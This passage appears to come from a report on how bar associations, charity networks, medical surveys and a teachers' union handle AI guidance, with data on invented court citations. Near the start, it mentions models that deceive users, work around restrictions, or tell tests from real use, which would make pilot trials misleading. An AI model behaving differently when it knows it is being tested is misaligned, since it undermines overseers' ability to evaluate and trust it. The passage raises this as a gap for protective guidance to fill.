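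| National Association of Social Workers | Breach of confidence, recording without consent | Get consent; protect records | The social worker; the association or a licensing board | For members, and where a state adopts the code | Revised code |

### Risks that the guidance leaves out

Most of these bodies make the individual professional responsible for the result, and most expect some disclosure and protection of private information. All of this addresses use-level risks. Guidance on model-level risks, which users alone can't fix, is harder to find.

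Among New York's 20 guidelines, 1B on reliability and 9E on agents come closest to covering models that deceive their users, behave differently during tests or work around their restrictions. The glossary defines 15 terms, including "hallucination", "AI agent" and "synthetic media", but has no entry for these behaviours. California's guidance goes slightly further. It says that even the people who build generative AI are unclear about how it works, that lawyers should know a system's common failure modes, and that several agents working together can compound errors and bias.

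California's guidance leaves lawyers to deal with faults themselves. They must understand the tool, supervise it and check it again after updates. The State Bar does not ask them to report faults to the developer or to the Bar itself, which could then see whether other firms had the same trouble. A lawyer who finds that an agent has sent a client's document to the wrong place will look for a flaw in the firm's settings, and may never learn that the fault was in the product.

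A firm that relies on a trial run to meet its duty of competence also assumes that the trial is informative. A cautious firm might try an agent on closed cases for a month before using it on current ones. But if the agent could tell a test from real use, as some models can, its good behaviour on the closed cases would be weaker evidence than the firm supposed. The firm could still keep the agent's permissions narrow after the trial.

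An ethics committee has good reasons to leave such matters alone. It has no laboratory and no authority over AI companies, and lawyers could not follow a rule requiring them to prevent deceptive behaviour in a model. But a committee could still ask lawyers to take steps within their reach, such as requesting independent test results from vendors or refusing contracts that allow the model to change without notice. A newsletter from the Ontario Bar Association already advises lawyers who work on agentic AI matters to insist on logs, which would make it possible to reconstruct a failure.

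### Who carries the blame

Critics complain that such guidance moves liability from the companies that build AI to the individuals who use it. The professional has to understand the system, check its work, protect the data and answer for mistakes, while the vendor may limit its own liability by contract. The complaint is strongest for people who work alone. Walter, a lawyer who advises small companies, thinks the principles in Opinion 512 are right but says that bar associations write as if every lawyer had a large firm's resources. A sole practitioner has the same duties as a lawyer at a firm of 500, but has no committee to draft the policy or IT staff to examine the vendor's security.

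Walter adds that affordable consumer tools often come with terms written to protect the vendor, and that some insurers now require a written AI policy for malpractice cover. The essay overstates some of the burden on lawyers. Walter says Opinion 512 requires them to keep training records and document their choice of vendor, but the opinion calls for clear policies and training and doesn't specify those records. Walter also says lawyers are responsible for an assistant's AI use even if they know nothing about it. Under the Model Rules, supervisors must make reasonable efforts to prevent misconduct, and they are responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they ordered it, approved it or knew in time to limit the damage. But lawyers who sign a brief are responsible for what is in it.

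Defenders of the guidance reply that only the professional can check the AI's output. An AI company does not know the facts of a client's case or whether a precedent helps the argument, and confidentiality prevents the lawyer from sharing the file. Lawyers were responsible for their filings long before AI, and if they could blame the software, clients and courts would lose their main protection. Bar association guidance also doesn't release vendors from any duty they have under contract or product liability law.

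This reply is convincing about the work itself, because reading a case before citing it takes minutes and nobody is better placed to do it than the lawyer whose name is on the brief. It is much weaker about the tool, because a sole practitioner can't test a model's reliability across thousands of cases or inspect a vendor's security, and is unlikely to persuade a large company to change its terms.

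Walter's own remedies are modest and include a one-page policy, a short note on file about each vendor's terms and about 15 minutes a quarter reading new guidance. For the bar associations, Walter proposes model policies that small firms can fill in and a regularly updated list of vetted tools. The list would avoid much duplicated work. If 5,000 lawyers working alone use the same product and each takes two hours to read the vendor's terms properly, they spend 10,000 hours on the same documents. An association could do that reading once, repeat it whenever the terms changed and spend far more time on each review than any member could. It would take on some risk, since members might blame it for recommending a product that failed.

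A committee of the New York City Bar Association has gone further and called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Lawyers' duties would be more consistent across the states that adopted it, and discipline might be easier. But the Model Rules govern lawyers, so the framework would not directly bind the companies that make the tools.

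## How does AI guidance reach charities and community groups?

Nobody licenses the people who run a neighbourhood house or a youth charity, so they have no equivalent of a bar association to send them guidance on AI. Their advice mostly starts with government and reaches them through technology charities, legal help services and sector newsletters, each of which restates it for its own readers. In Australia, several of these bodies have been passing on the same government text since late 2025, so comparing their versions can show what advice reaches the manager of a small charity.

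The guidance is voluntary. Australia has no AI-specific law covering all sectors, but its privacy, consumer, discrimination and workplace safety laws still apply to organisations that use AI.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

The Australian government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024. An organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* to meet the standard in full. The first guardrail contained 21 numbered actions, from appointing accountable leaders to documenting a "training needs analysis".

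In October 2025 the National AI Centre, the government body that promotes AI adoption, condensed the ten guardrails into six practices. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) has a detailed version and a beginner's version, Foundations, which lists 13 actions for getting started and 17 for later. Comparing the texts shows roughly how the guardrails correspond to the practices.

| Practice in 2025 | Guardrails it took over |
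|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Accountability (1) |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Engaging the people affected (10); letting them challenge AI decisions (7) |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Risk management (2) |
| 4. Share essential information | Telling people about AI use (6); openness between suppliers and buyers (8); record-keeping (9) |
| 5. Test and monitor | Testing (4); data quality and security (3) |
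| 6. Maintain human control | Human oversight (5) |

Much of the shortening helps small organisations. The old standard recommended writing a supplier's risk management processes into the contract, which a charity with five staff can't negotiate with a large software company. Foundations recommends that buyers "ask for proof" that the supplier has tested the product, which takes one email. The Centre also added templates for an AI policy and a register of AI tools, and it encourages organisations to start small.

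Other changes weakened the advice. Records used to be for outsiders to assess compliance, but in Foundations they are mainly for self-review. The biggest loss is in the protection of Indigenous data. The 2024 standard asked organisations that used data from or about First Nations communities to respect those communities' right to govern it. That meant getting free, prior and informed consent before starting an AI project, and letting communities withdraw consent if the use changed. Foundations doesn't mention Indigenous data, and asks only for particular attention to "vulnerable or marginalised cohorts". Yet it is the version small housing and family services are most likely to read, and many of them hold Indigenous data.

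### Infoxchange, Community Directors and Not-for-profit Law

Infoxchange is a non-profit that supplies technology and training to community organisations. A month after the new guidance came out, it published *New Australian national standards for AI adoption for your organisation* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, but Infoxchange called it "standards" and described adopting it as essential for protecting the communities that charities support. This wording may get a busy manager's attention, but it could also make them think the charity is breaking a rule. The article ends by inviting readers to book a consultation with Infoxchange's experts, so Infoxchange has some interest in making the task sound urgent.

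*Responsible AI for social impact* (Worrall, 2026) describes the National AI Centre's partnership with Infoxchange, which has since added material that the government text lacked. Infoxchange's website now offers self-paced courses on the six practices, an interactive tool for AI decisions, advice on involving employees and a guide for not-for-profits on buying AI. The Centre chose Infoxchange because community organisations already trust and use it. But an online course is less like the American extension centres' regular visits than the printed guidance and meetings that changed medical practice only slightly.

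More help may come from NFP Digital Futures, a programme to raise the sector's digital skills by 2030. PwC's *Helping not-for-profits thrive in the age of AI* reports that it has $16 million in early funding. Infoxchange says that more than 38,000 government and community service organisations use its products. Divided among that many organisations, the funding would come to about $420 each, a small fraction of what the extension centres spent per clinician.

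The Institute of Community Directors Australia, which serves board and committee members of not-for-profits, covered the guidance in its newsletter within a week. Place (2025) compared the guidance to a driving manual for a new car and pointed charities to the templates, but didn't list the six practices. The article also describes Foundations as being about low-risk uses of AI, although the Centre wrote it for organisations in the early stages of adoption, whatever they use AI for, and included mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. A charity whose first AI tool sorts clients by need might conclude that Foundations isn't meant for it, which would leave only the version for governance professionals and technical experts.

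The Institute also heard from the sector at a roundtable it held in March 2026. Place (2026) reported that First Nations data sovereignty, which the government had left out of the beginner's version five months earlier, was one of the main themes. Infoxchange's chief executive, David Spriggs, who attended, called it "a huge issue". Another lesson was that people in the sector use AI whether or not their organisation has approved it.

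*Artificial intelligence* (August 2026), a guide from Justice Connect's Not-for-profit Law service, is the fullest restatement of AI guidance for charities and community groups, and it adds information about their legal obligations. For example, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The guide also warns that many AI providers' terms make customers accept most or all of the risk, even when the tool is defective. For AI agents, it recommends that organisations define which tasks an agent may do, which need human review and which only a person may do.

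Ten months after the government condensed its ten guardrails into six practices, Not-for-profit Law's guide still lists both sets, along with the eight national AI ethics principles, so a volunteer treasurer has to work through 24 overlapping headings. Not-for-profit Law does reassure light users, such as an organisation that only uses an AI transcription tool, that they may not need to consider every guardrail and practice in detail. That advice is sensible for committee minutes but risky for a family violence service that transcribes client interviews. The guide lists note-taking as lower risk and sensitive personal information as higher risk, and the transcript of such an interview falls into both categories.

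The guide compares two invented employees, Sarah and Ben, who both use ChatGPT to draft board reports and social media posts. Sarah's organisation has no AI policy, and she tells nobody she uses the tool. Ben tells his supervisor, checks the facts and follows a written policy. The example makes good practice look manageable, because Ben uses the same tool for the same jobs.

### The right to challenge a decision

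One of the practices, giving people the chance to question a use of AI that affected them, matters more to a charity's clients than to its staff.

| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| The ten guardrails (2024) | A process for people affected by AI to challenge its use and contest decisions |
| Foundations (October 2025) | Channels for reporting problems and questioning decisions, stronger where the impact is more serious, and the means to put things right |
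| Community Directors article (October 2025) | Nothing on this |
| Infoxchange article (November 2025) | Keeping people "at the centre", with no way to complain |
| Not-for-profit Law guide (August 2026) | Repeats the guardrail, but leaves it out of the list of things to put in an AI policy |

Infoxchange's courses cover all six practices, but a manager with an hour to write a policy will probably work from Not-for-profit Law's list. It covers who oversees AI, how to manage risk, what training to give, human review and what happens to staff who break the policy, but it doesn't include a way for clients to object. The guide is about legal risk, so it concentrates on what might get the organisation into trouble.

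In *Artificial Intelligence and Australian Charities*, a University of Queensland white paper, Weinert and Wang (2026) trace this kind of gap to charity law. Much like company directors, charity board members must act with reasonable care and in their organisation's best interests, which assumes that they can understand a decision, explain it and answer for it. But a board may approve an AI tool without knowing how it reaches its results. The tool can then make thousands of decisions that are each too small to go to the board but together change who gets help. If someone is harmed, the charity, the vendor and the data supplier can each blame the others.

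Weinert and Wang argue that board members owe these duties to the charity and its purposes, so a board that follows a careful process can meet its obligations even if an AI tool treats some clients unfairly. Those clients are badly placed to object. A homeless person can't shop around for another provider, may not know that software was involved, and may fear losing future help by complaining. Weinert and Wang also say that the charity regulator's AI guidance gives boards little concrete direction.

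The paper is a legal argument, and its starkest cases, such as an algorithm that denies someone accommodation, are hypothetical. It also gives real examples of AI that affects services. The Smith Family, a children's education charity, uses predictive analytics to identify children at risk of dropping out of school. Most charities use AI for more routine tasks. In the Infoxchange survey discussed below, 76% of the organisations that used generative AI used it for writing and editing, and 48% used it for meeting notes. The survey had no separate category for deciding who gets help, so it doesn't measure how rare that use is.

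### What the manager would write

Take a charity that gives out food parcels and small rent grants. It has a coordinator paid for three days a week, 15 volunteers and a committee. Having read the government text as well as the retellings, the coordinator might write this:

1. The coordinator is responsible for how we use AI. Ask before you use a new tool, or a new AI feature in software we already have.
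2. We use AI to draft newsletters, posters and grant applications.
3. Never put information about a client, donor or volunteer into an AI tool, and don't use one to record conversations with clients.
4. Whoever uses AI checks every fact against the original source before anyone else relies on it.
5. A person decides who gets help, how much and how soon. AI does not rank or refuse anyone.
6. If you think our use of AI affected how we treated you, you can ask a person to look again. Tell any volunteer or ring the office. You don't have to write anything down. A committee member who wasn't involved will reply within five working days, and asking will never affect the help you get.
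7. Tell the coordinator about mistakes the same day, so that we can correct them and contact anyone affected.
8. The committee reviews this page every year.

Rules 3 and 4 come almost directly from Not-for-profit Law's advice. Rule 5 is stricter than the guide, which accepts using AI to help allocate grants if the organisation checks it for bias and people approve the results. A charity this small couldn't do the bias check, and Weinert and Wang argue that charities should hold back from using systems they can't oversee. Rule 6 restores practice 2. It promises an answer from someone who wasn't involved, because a complaint handled by the person who made the decision isn't much use. It is also addressed to clients, so the page belongs on the wall as well as in the volunteers' folder.

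The policy leaves out most of the 13 starting actions, including the stakeholder impact assessment and asking suppliers for proof of testing. That seems reasonable for a charity that only uses AI to draft newsletters, because it keeps the policy to a page people will read. If the charity later bought software to assess rent applications, it would need the other actions too.

### How many charities have a policy?

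The best Australian figures are in Infoxchange's *Digital Technology in the Not-for-profit Sector Report* (2025), a survey of 824 organisations, three-quarters of them in Australia and the rest in New Zealand. A fifth were run entirely by volunteers and another quarter had one to five employees. Two-thirds (67%) used generative AI, while 14% had an AI policy, framework or guideline. So at least 53% of the organisations used generative AI without a policy, or about four in five of those that used it.

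Half of the organisations said they planned to write a policy. Another 35% either saw no need for one or had no capacity. The survey offered those as a single answer, although a manager who sees no need has to be persuaded and one with no time needs a finished page to adapt. The only answer that mentioned AI training combined it with having a policy, so at most 14% of organisations could have reported both.

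These organisations chose to take part in a survey about technology, so they are probably better connected than most. The AI figures may still be too low, because one person answered for each organisation and may not know what volunteers do on their phones. Organisations can also end up with AI they didn't choose because it is built into their software. The share using such software rose from 12% to 27% in a year. Infoxchange surveyed 966 organisations for its 2026 edition, published in November, and found that they had made significant progress in adopting tools and that risks were growing.

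Britain's charities have moved faster on policies. *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down* (Amar, 2026) reports that the share with an AI policy rose from 16% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, when Infoxchange found 14%. The mix of respondents doesn't explain the difference. Even if none of the volunteer-run groups in the Infoxchange survey had a policy, leaving them out would only raise its figure to 17.5%. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

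The British rise in formal policies may already have stalled, since ICAEW's *Bridging the gap* puts the share of charities without one at 51%. Policies have also spread further than understanding. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that in this year's Charity Digital Skills survey, a third of boards had poor AI skills and 46% of charities had no trustee with digital skills. The share of charities that lacked trust in AI tools rose from 15% to 35% in a year. The survey had 807 respondents, 71% of them from charities with incomes of up to £1 million. Figures for AI use depend heavily on who has replied and how the researchers describe use. Amar's interim count had 88% of charities using AI daily, while the survey's final results had 79% using it routinely.

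British charities have also learned that careless use of AI can harm them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was receiving about 1,000 applications a month to register new charities in 2025. Weinert and Wang cite its head of registration, who said that applicants' AI-written answers were often too generic to describe what the organisation would do, which led to more rejections. In September 2026 an investment manager, Andrew Harper, told faith charities in London that AI shouldn't make decisions such as turning someone away, because a computer "cannot repent". Civil Society (2026) headlined its report of the event with a warning that an AI policy nobody has read "is not governance".

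### Groups and people the guidance misses

Most of this guidance assumes an organisation with a manager. The first action in Foundations is to appoint a senior leader to be responsible for AI governance, which makes little sense for six neighbours who run a community garden. Infoxchange found that 73% of organisations with five or fewer staff had no IT plan. Yet Not-for-profit Law points out that legal duties can apply even to an unincorporated group. Such a group may never have heard of Infoxchange or the Institute of Community Directors, and neither organisation has an obvious way to find the group.

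People who ask a chatbot about rent assistance at home are harder to reach, because no committee, policy or course covers what they do. Public libraries could reach some of them, since anyone can walk in and staff already help people with online forms. A notice beside the computers could tell people to check any answer about benefits on the official website, though it would miss people who only use a phone at home.

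Employers reach more people than any association does. A warehouse worker trained to check AI output at work may also do so when volunteering at a food bank. But workplace training usually covers tools that the employer has chosen and paid for, often on terms that protect the firm's data. A volunteer using a free personal account doesn't have that protection, and Not-for-profit Law says people should never enter personal information into that kind of tool.

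Justice Connect has also built help into its online intake form. Many people who need legal help don't know what kind of problem they have. Justice Connect collected nearly 15,000 samples of people describing legal problems in their own words, and volunteer lawyers made more than 67,000 annotations matching them to legal categories. The University of Melbourne used these to build an AI system that now runs in the form. Justice Connect reports a significant increase in people identifying their problem correctly, but gives no figure. Users don't have to read any guidance because the form's designers have already limited what the AI does.

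Software companies could do something similar for everyone by changing default settings, which matter more as AI is added to programs people already have. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI* points out that groups that decide on principle to stop using generative AI may find it hard, because common digital platforms now include it.

Login security gives some idea of what defaults can do. Infoxchange, whose report was sponsored by the login security company Okta, thinks more charities now use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, partly because the big platforms began to enforce it. By 2025, 86% of organisations with 151 to 500 staff had it on all their sensitive online systems, compared with 20% of volunteer-led ones. Some of those small groups probably use personal email accounts and free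 tools, where the platforms' rules for organisations don't apply. AI defaults, such as not training on what people type or putting a link to the official page under every answer about benefits, would therefore have to cover the free versions to reach these groups. An AI company could also remove such defaults at the next update without asking anyone.

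## Do professionals follow the AI guidance they are given?

Nobody appears to have measured how often licensed professionals follow the AI guidance they receive. Law has the closest thing to a record, because an opponent or a judge may discover a false citation, which a published decision then describes. Those decisions show that lawyers were still filing invented cases more than two years after the first bar associations warned them. The number of decisions has fallen during 2026, but better software is at least as good an explanation as better habits. In medicine, the evidence is mostly surveys in which doctors report their own use of AI.

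### Invented citations in court

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began listing court decisions about material that AI had invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. It has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that a decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list isn't meant to cover every false citation.

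Most of the people who filed this material were not lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders with figures updated to April 2026, attributes 803 of 1,345 incidents (60%) to people representing themselves, 509 (38%) to lawyers and 16 to judges.

The lawyers mostly worked in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, read the orders in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. But small firms make up much of the American profession, and Pfefferkorn did not compare these figures with small firms' share of court filings, so these firms may be no more careless than large ones.

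In mid-January 2026, when the list had 806 cases, at least 186 (23%) had led to a financial penalty and 70 (9%) to a referral to a regulator, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. A California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction in a 2025 case, and lawyers in that state must report any sanction of more than $1,000 to the State Bar themselves. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

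Discipline by regulators is newer and still rare. The State Bar of California has suspended one lawyer for a year, with 30 days to be served, and has charged two others, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. Judges tend to be gentler with people who don't have lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have not imposed big fines on them.

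### Why the count can mislead

The number of recorded cases of AI-invented citations depends on how many filings people write with AI, how many of those filings contain an invented citation, and how many of the invented citations a court notices and writes about. Only the second factor depends much on whether lawyers follow guidance.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
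| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 400 |
| Share that a court catches and records | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 80 |

Recorded cases have quadrupled, and a newspaper would probably report a crisis. But the error rate per use has halved.

Use of AI in court papers has certainly grown, although nobody knows by how much. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of those from 2023 as AI-generated, and 18% of those from 2026. Stanford researchers estimated that AI-assisted drafting went from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in Santa Clara, California, in 2026. But they also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might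 Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Surveys also show AI use growing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Choosing too large a denominator is as misleading as having none. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented hallucination cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023. The resulting rate of about one in 42,000 is falsely reassuring, because many of the 40 million cases involved no AI and nobody has checked the citations in most of the rest.

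Detection has also changed, because judges and opposing parties now know what to look for and people send cases to Charlotin, whose list did not exist before April 2025. About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States, partly because its court records are easier to search. Detection could start to fall once false citations are no longer a novelty, because a judge may ignore one without writing about it, and the list would then miss it.

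Delays in recording cases may partly explain the fall during 2026. Subtracting this year's cases from the total leaves 944 from before 2026, but the list had only 806 cases in mid-January, so at least 138 older cases, about 15%, were added later. If the third quarter of 2026 is equally incomplete, its final total will be about 440, close to the figures for the first two quarters. The fourth quarter is on course for only about 200. A 15% shortfall would not explain a drop that large, but the newest quarter is also likely to be the least complete.

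Decisions also come months after the filings they concern. The lawyer in the Fletcher case filed the brief about five months before the court sanctioned them. A drop in decisions this autumn may therefore reflect what lawyers and their software were doing in the spring.

The errors are also changing. Elrod notes that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that don't exist. A lawyer who follows the advice to confirm that each case exists, but doesn't read it, will miss these errors.

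### What doctors report

Doctors' mistakes with AI rarely end up in public judgments, so researchers have to ask doctors what they do. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of 1,006 UK GPs, found broad agreement that they needed more support and training. GPs who used generative AI were much more hopeful about it than those who did not, including about its effects on diagnosis and empathy. The GPs disagreed about who would be accountable if something went wrong, and the researchers were struck by how little they discussed patients' privacy.

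*Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* reports a smaller survey, which approached all 42 eligible cancer doctors in Luxembourg in 2026 and received 25 replies. All 25 had used a large language model for some purpose, 13 of them for non-clinical work and five to help with clinical decisions. Twenty-two of the 25 had no formal training in AI, so at least two of the five who used a model for clinical decisions were doing so without it. With so few replies, the true share without formal training could be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

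It is hard to find good figures on whether doctors have read their professional body's AI guidance, or whether they ask patients before using an AI tool. Surveys alone would not settle this, because doctors can misreport their own practice. Ontario's obstetricians reported far fewer caesareans than hospital records showed, and GPs might similarly overstate how carefully they check an AI scribe's notes.

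A clinic could check more directly whether its GPs review AI-drafted notes by keeping a sample of consultation recordings, with patients' permission, and having a second doctor compare them with the signed notes. The scribe software could also log how long each draft stayed open before the GP approved it. A GP who approves a page of notes in four seconds has not read them. A longer time would be weaker evidence that the GP had read them, since they may have been talking to the next patient, but the log would take almost no effort to collect.

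### Advice, fines, employers and better software

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for this year's fall in cases, and some experimental evidence suggests that software matters a great deal. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early models invented about 25% of their citations, and a model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%. No trial of written guidance has come near this roughly twentyfold reduction in errors.

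However, the improvement did not continue. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57%, and newer models also cited more cases per document. Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that the problem would not correct itself. The quarterly figures since then look better than the team expected, and today's models are newer than any they tested, so Charlotin may still be right.

These differences are large for a lawyer who doesn't check citations. If a brief has ten citations and each is equally likely to be false, the chance of at least one invented case is 49% at GPT-5.1's error rate and 12% at the best 2024 model's.

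The evidence that advice works is weaker. After the first fake-citation scandal in 2023, Elrod's court considered making everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many commenters thought existing rules were enough, and the court settled for a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings. By February 2026, Elrod wrote, the problem had grown despite news stories, training courses and judges' warnings. The notice may have prevented some errors, but we can't tell from one court's experience.

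People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison, because bar associations don't write for them and regulators can't suspend them. If guidance and discipline had made lawyers more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen, but it was 39% in mid-January 2026 and 38% in April. Three months is a short time, and different people sorted the cases. According to *Pro Se Automation*, self-represented people's share of federal civil lawsuits, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. That alone should have pushed the lawyers' share down. So there is little sign that lawyers improved faster than people who receive no professional advice.

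Fines alone are probably too small to change much. A lawyer on a fixed fee might save $450 worth of time by not reading the cited cases. A $2,500 fine outweighs that saving only if the lawyer has more than an 18% chance of being fined for each unchecked brief. At GPT-5.1's error rate, courts would have to catch and fine more than a third of the lawyers whose briefs contained an invented case. The same fine becomes a weaker reason to check as software makes fewer errors. With the best 2024 model, only 12% of briefs would contain an invented case, so the fine would be too small even if courts caught every one.

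Few lawyers make this calculation, and losing a client's case or facing a suspension costs far more than $2,500. Pfefferkorn also found many cases in which the lawyer seems not to have understood that AI tools could be wrong. A sanction can teach them this, but only after the brief has been filed. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* (2025) describes a California lawyer who took a class on AI ethics after a judge questioned a motion, and promised to take another. But five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases. One appeared in four within 30 days, which probably left too little time for the first order to have any effect.

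Employers, unlike courts and regulators, can catch errors in a brief before it leaves the office, but having an AI policy doesn't guarantee that they will. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, the lawyer only removed the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. This one case can't show how well such policies work in general, because nobody writes about the briefs that a firm's checks corrected.

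Insurers could have more influence than their low profile suggests, since a small firm may be unable to practise safely without cover. Some already ask for a written AI policy. They also hold claims records from many firms, so they could compare claims against firms that must have a second person check citations with claims against firms that need only a written AI policy. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison.

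Better software is currently the best-supported explanation for this year's fall in cases, mainly because an experiment shows that the choice of model can change the error rate many times over. The argument that advice, fines, employers' rules or insurers' terms caused the fall is based on anecdotes and their expected effects.

### A study that could settle it

Bar associations issued their guidance at different times, which lets researchers compare states. Michigan's state bar published an opinion in October 2023, Florida's followed in January 2024, and a committee of New Jersey's Supreme Court issued guidelines six days later, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Ethics CLE*. By 23 January 2026, at least ten states and the District of Columbia had formal guidance, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). Many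 other states still had none.

A researcher would first draw a random sample of court filings from every state for each quarter since 2022, whether or not anybody had complained about them, and check every citation. They would then compare the change in states that issued guidance with the change over the same period in states that had not yet done so. If the share of filings with an invented citation rose from 1% to 1.5% in the first group and from 1% to 2% in the second, guidance would have kept the rate half a point lower than it would otherwise have been. Without the second group for comparison, the rise in the first would look like evidence that guidance had failed.

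To have an 80% chance of detecting that half-point difference, the researcher would need about 68,000 filings, with 17,000 from each group before the guidance and 17,000 from each afterwards. The real number would be higher because lawyers in the same state or firm tend to behave alike. Software would have to do most of the checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Legal citations are harder to audit because free databases of American cases are incomplete. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that one such database lacked, so a person would have to confirm each suspected fake.

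Other events would complicate the comparison. The American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion reached every state at once, and a bar association may issue guidance because of a local scandal that would make lawyers more careful anyway. Self-represented people in the same courts could serve as a comparison group, because they use much the same software and appear before the same judges but are not the audience for the guidance. States that issued guidance late would be more informative than those that did so in 2023, when few filings involved AI and guidance had little to prevent.

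Nobody appears to have published a study of whether professionals follow the AI guidance they are given. There will be more opportunities to do one, because *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California's State Bar and Texas have each proposed rules that would make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their citations.

Judges' orders on AI offer a cleaner test of the related question of whether such orders affect the citations lawyers file. American judges have issued more than 100 of them, some banning AI and others requiring lawyers to disclose it. Federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so within the same court, lawyers who appear before a judge with an order should be much like those who appear before a judge without one. A researcher could compare the citations in the two sets of filings. The difference would probably understate the orders' effect, because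 a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge may do so for other judges too.

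## Can a union or association bind AI companies to rules?

Professional bodies can discipline a lawyer for citing a case that AI software invented, but they can't discipline the company that made the software. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, has tried to bind AI companies directly by asking them to sign a contract. Microsoft signed in September 2026 and Anthropic in November. The contract limits what the companies may do with schools' data and how their school products may behave. A school district that adopts its terms can sue over a breach.

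### An academy that the companies pay for

The AFT has about 1.8 million members, including teachers, other school staff, nurses and public employees. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre in Manhattan that it runs with its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were partners, and the budget was $23 million over five years. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile article, breaks this down as $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic.

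The AFT says the Academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of American teachers, in five years. Its funding works out at $57.50 each, roughly a hundredth of what the extension centres spent per doctor who adopted electronic records. That is enough for workshops and online courses, but not for an adviser who visits every school.

In 2024 the union also published nine non-binding principles for using technology in schools. When Anthropic launched a version of its Claude chatbot for American teachers in July 2026, it was already working with the union on what both called a "gold standard" for privacy, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*. On 7 September Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed a 31-page contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The Academy, not the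 union, is the party on the schools' side.

### What the companies promised

The Standard has ten principles, and a company that signs must follow all of them.

| Principle | Main promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | The company won't use data from students, teachers or schools to improve AI models | A safety exception; some technical data |
| 2. Collect little | No keystroke logging, long-term profiling or biometrics | A district can approve exceptions in writing; two Microsoft public-speaking tools are exempt |
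| 3. Schools own their data | The company won't sell the data or use it for advertising, and deletes it when told to | Deletion can take 180 days |
| 4. Human oversight | People can review AI decisions; no companion chatbots | Wrong answers are not a breach if the company keeps reasonable safeguards |
| 5. Accountability | Independent certificates; notice of a data breach within 72 hours | A company can sign while still working towards a certificate |
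| 6. Security | Encryption, limits on staff access, yearly tests by outside specialists | The Academy sees the test results on request, in confidence |
| 7. Families | A plain-language guide within 90 days | Families and districts cannot enforce this |
| 8. Equity | Accessible products; an independent study within 12 months | Districts cannot enforce the study |
| 9. Changes and leaving | Notice of major new features, and free export of data | A notice on a website can be enough |
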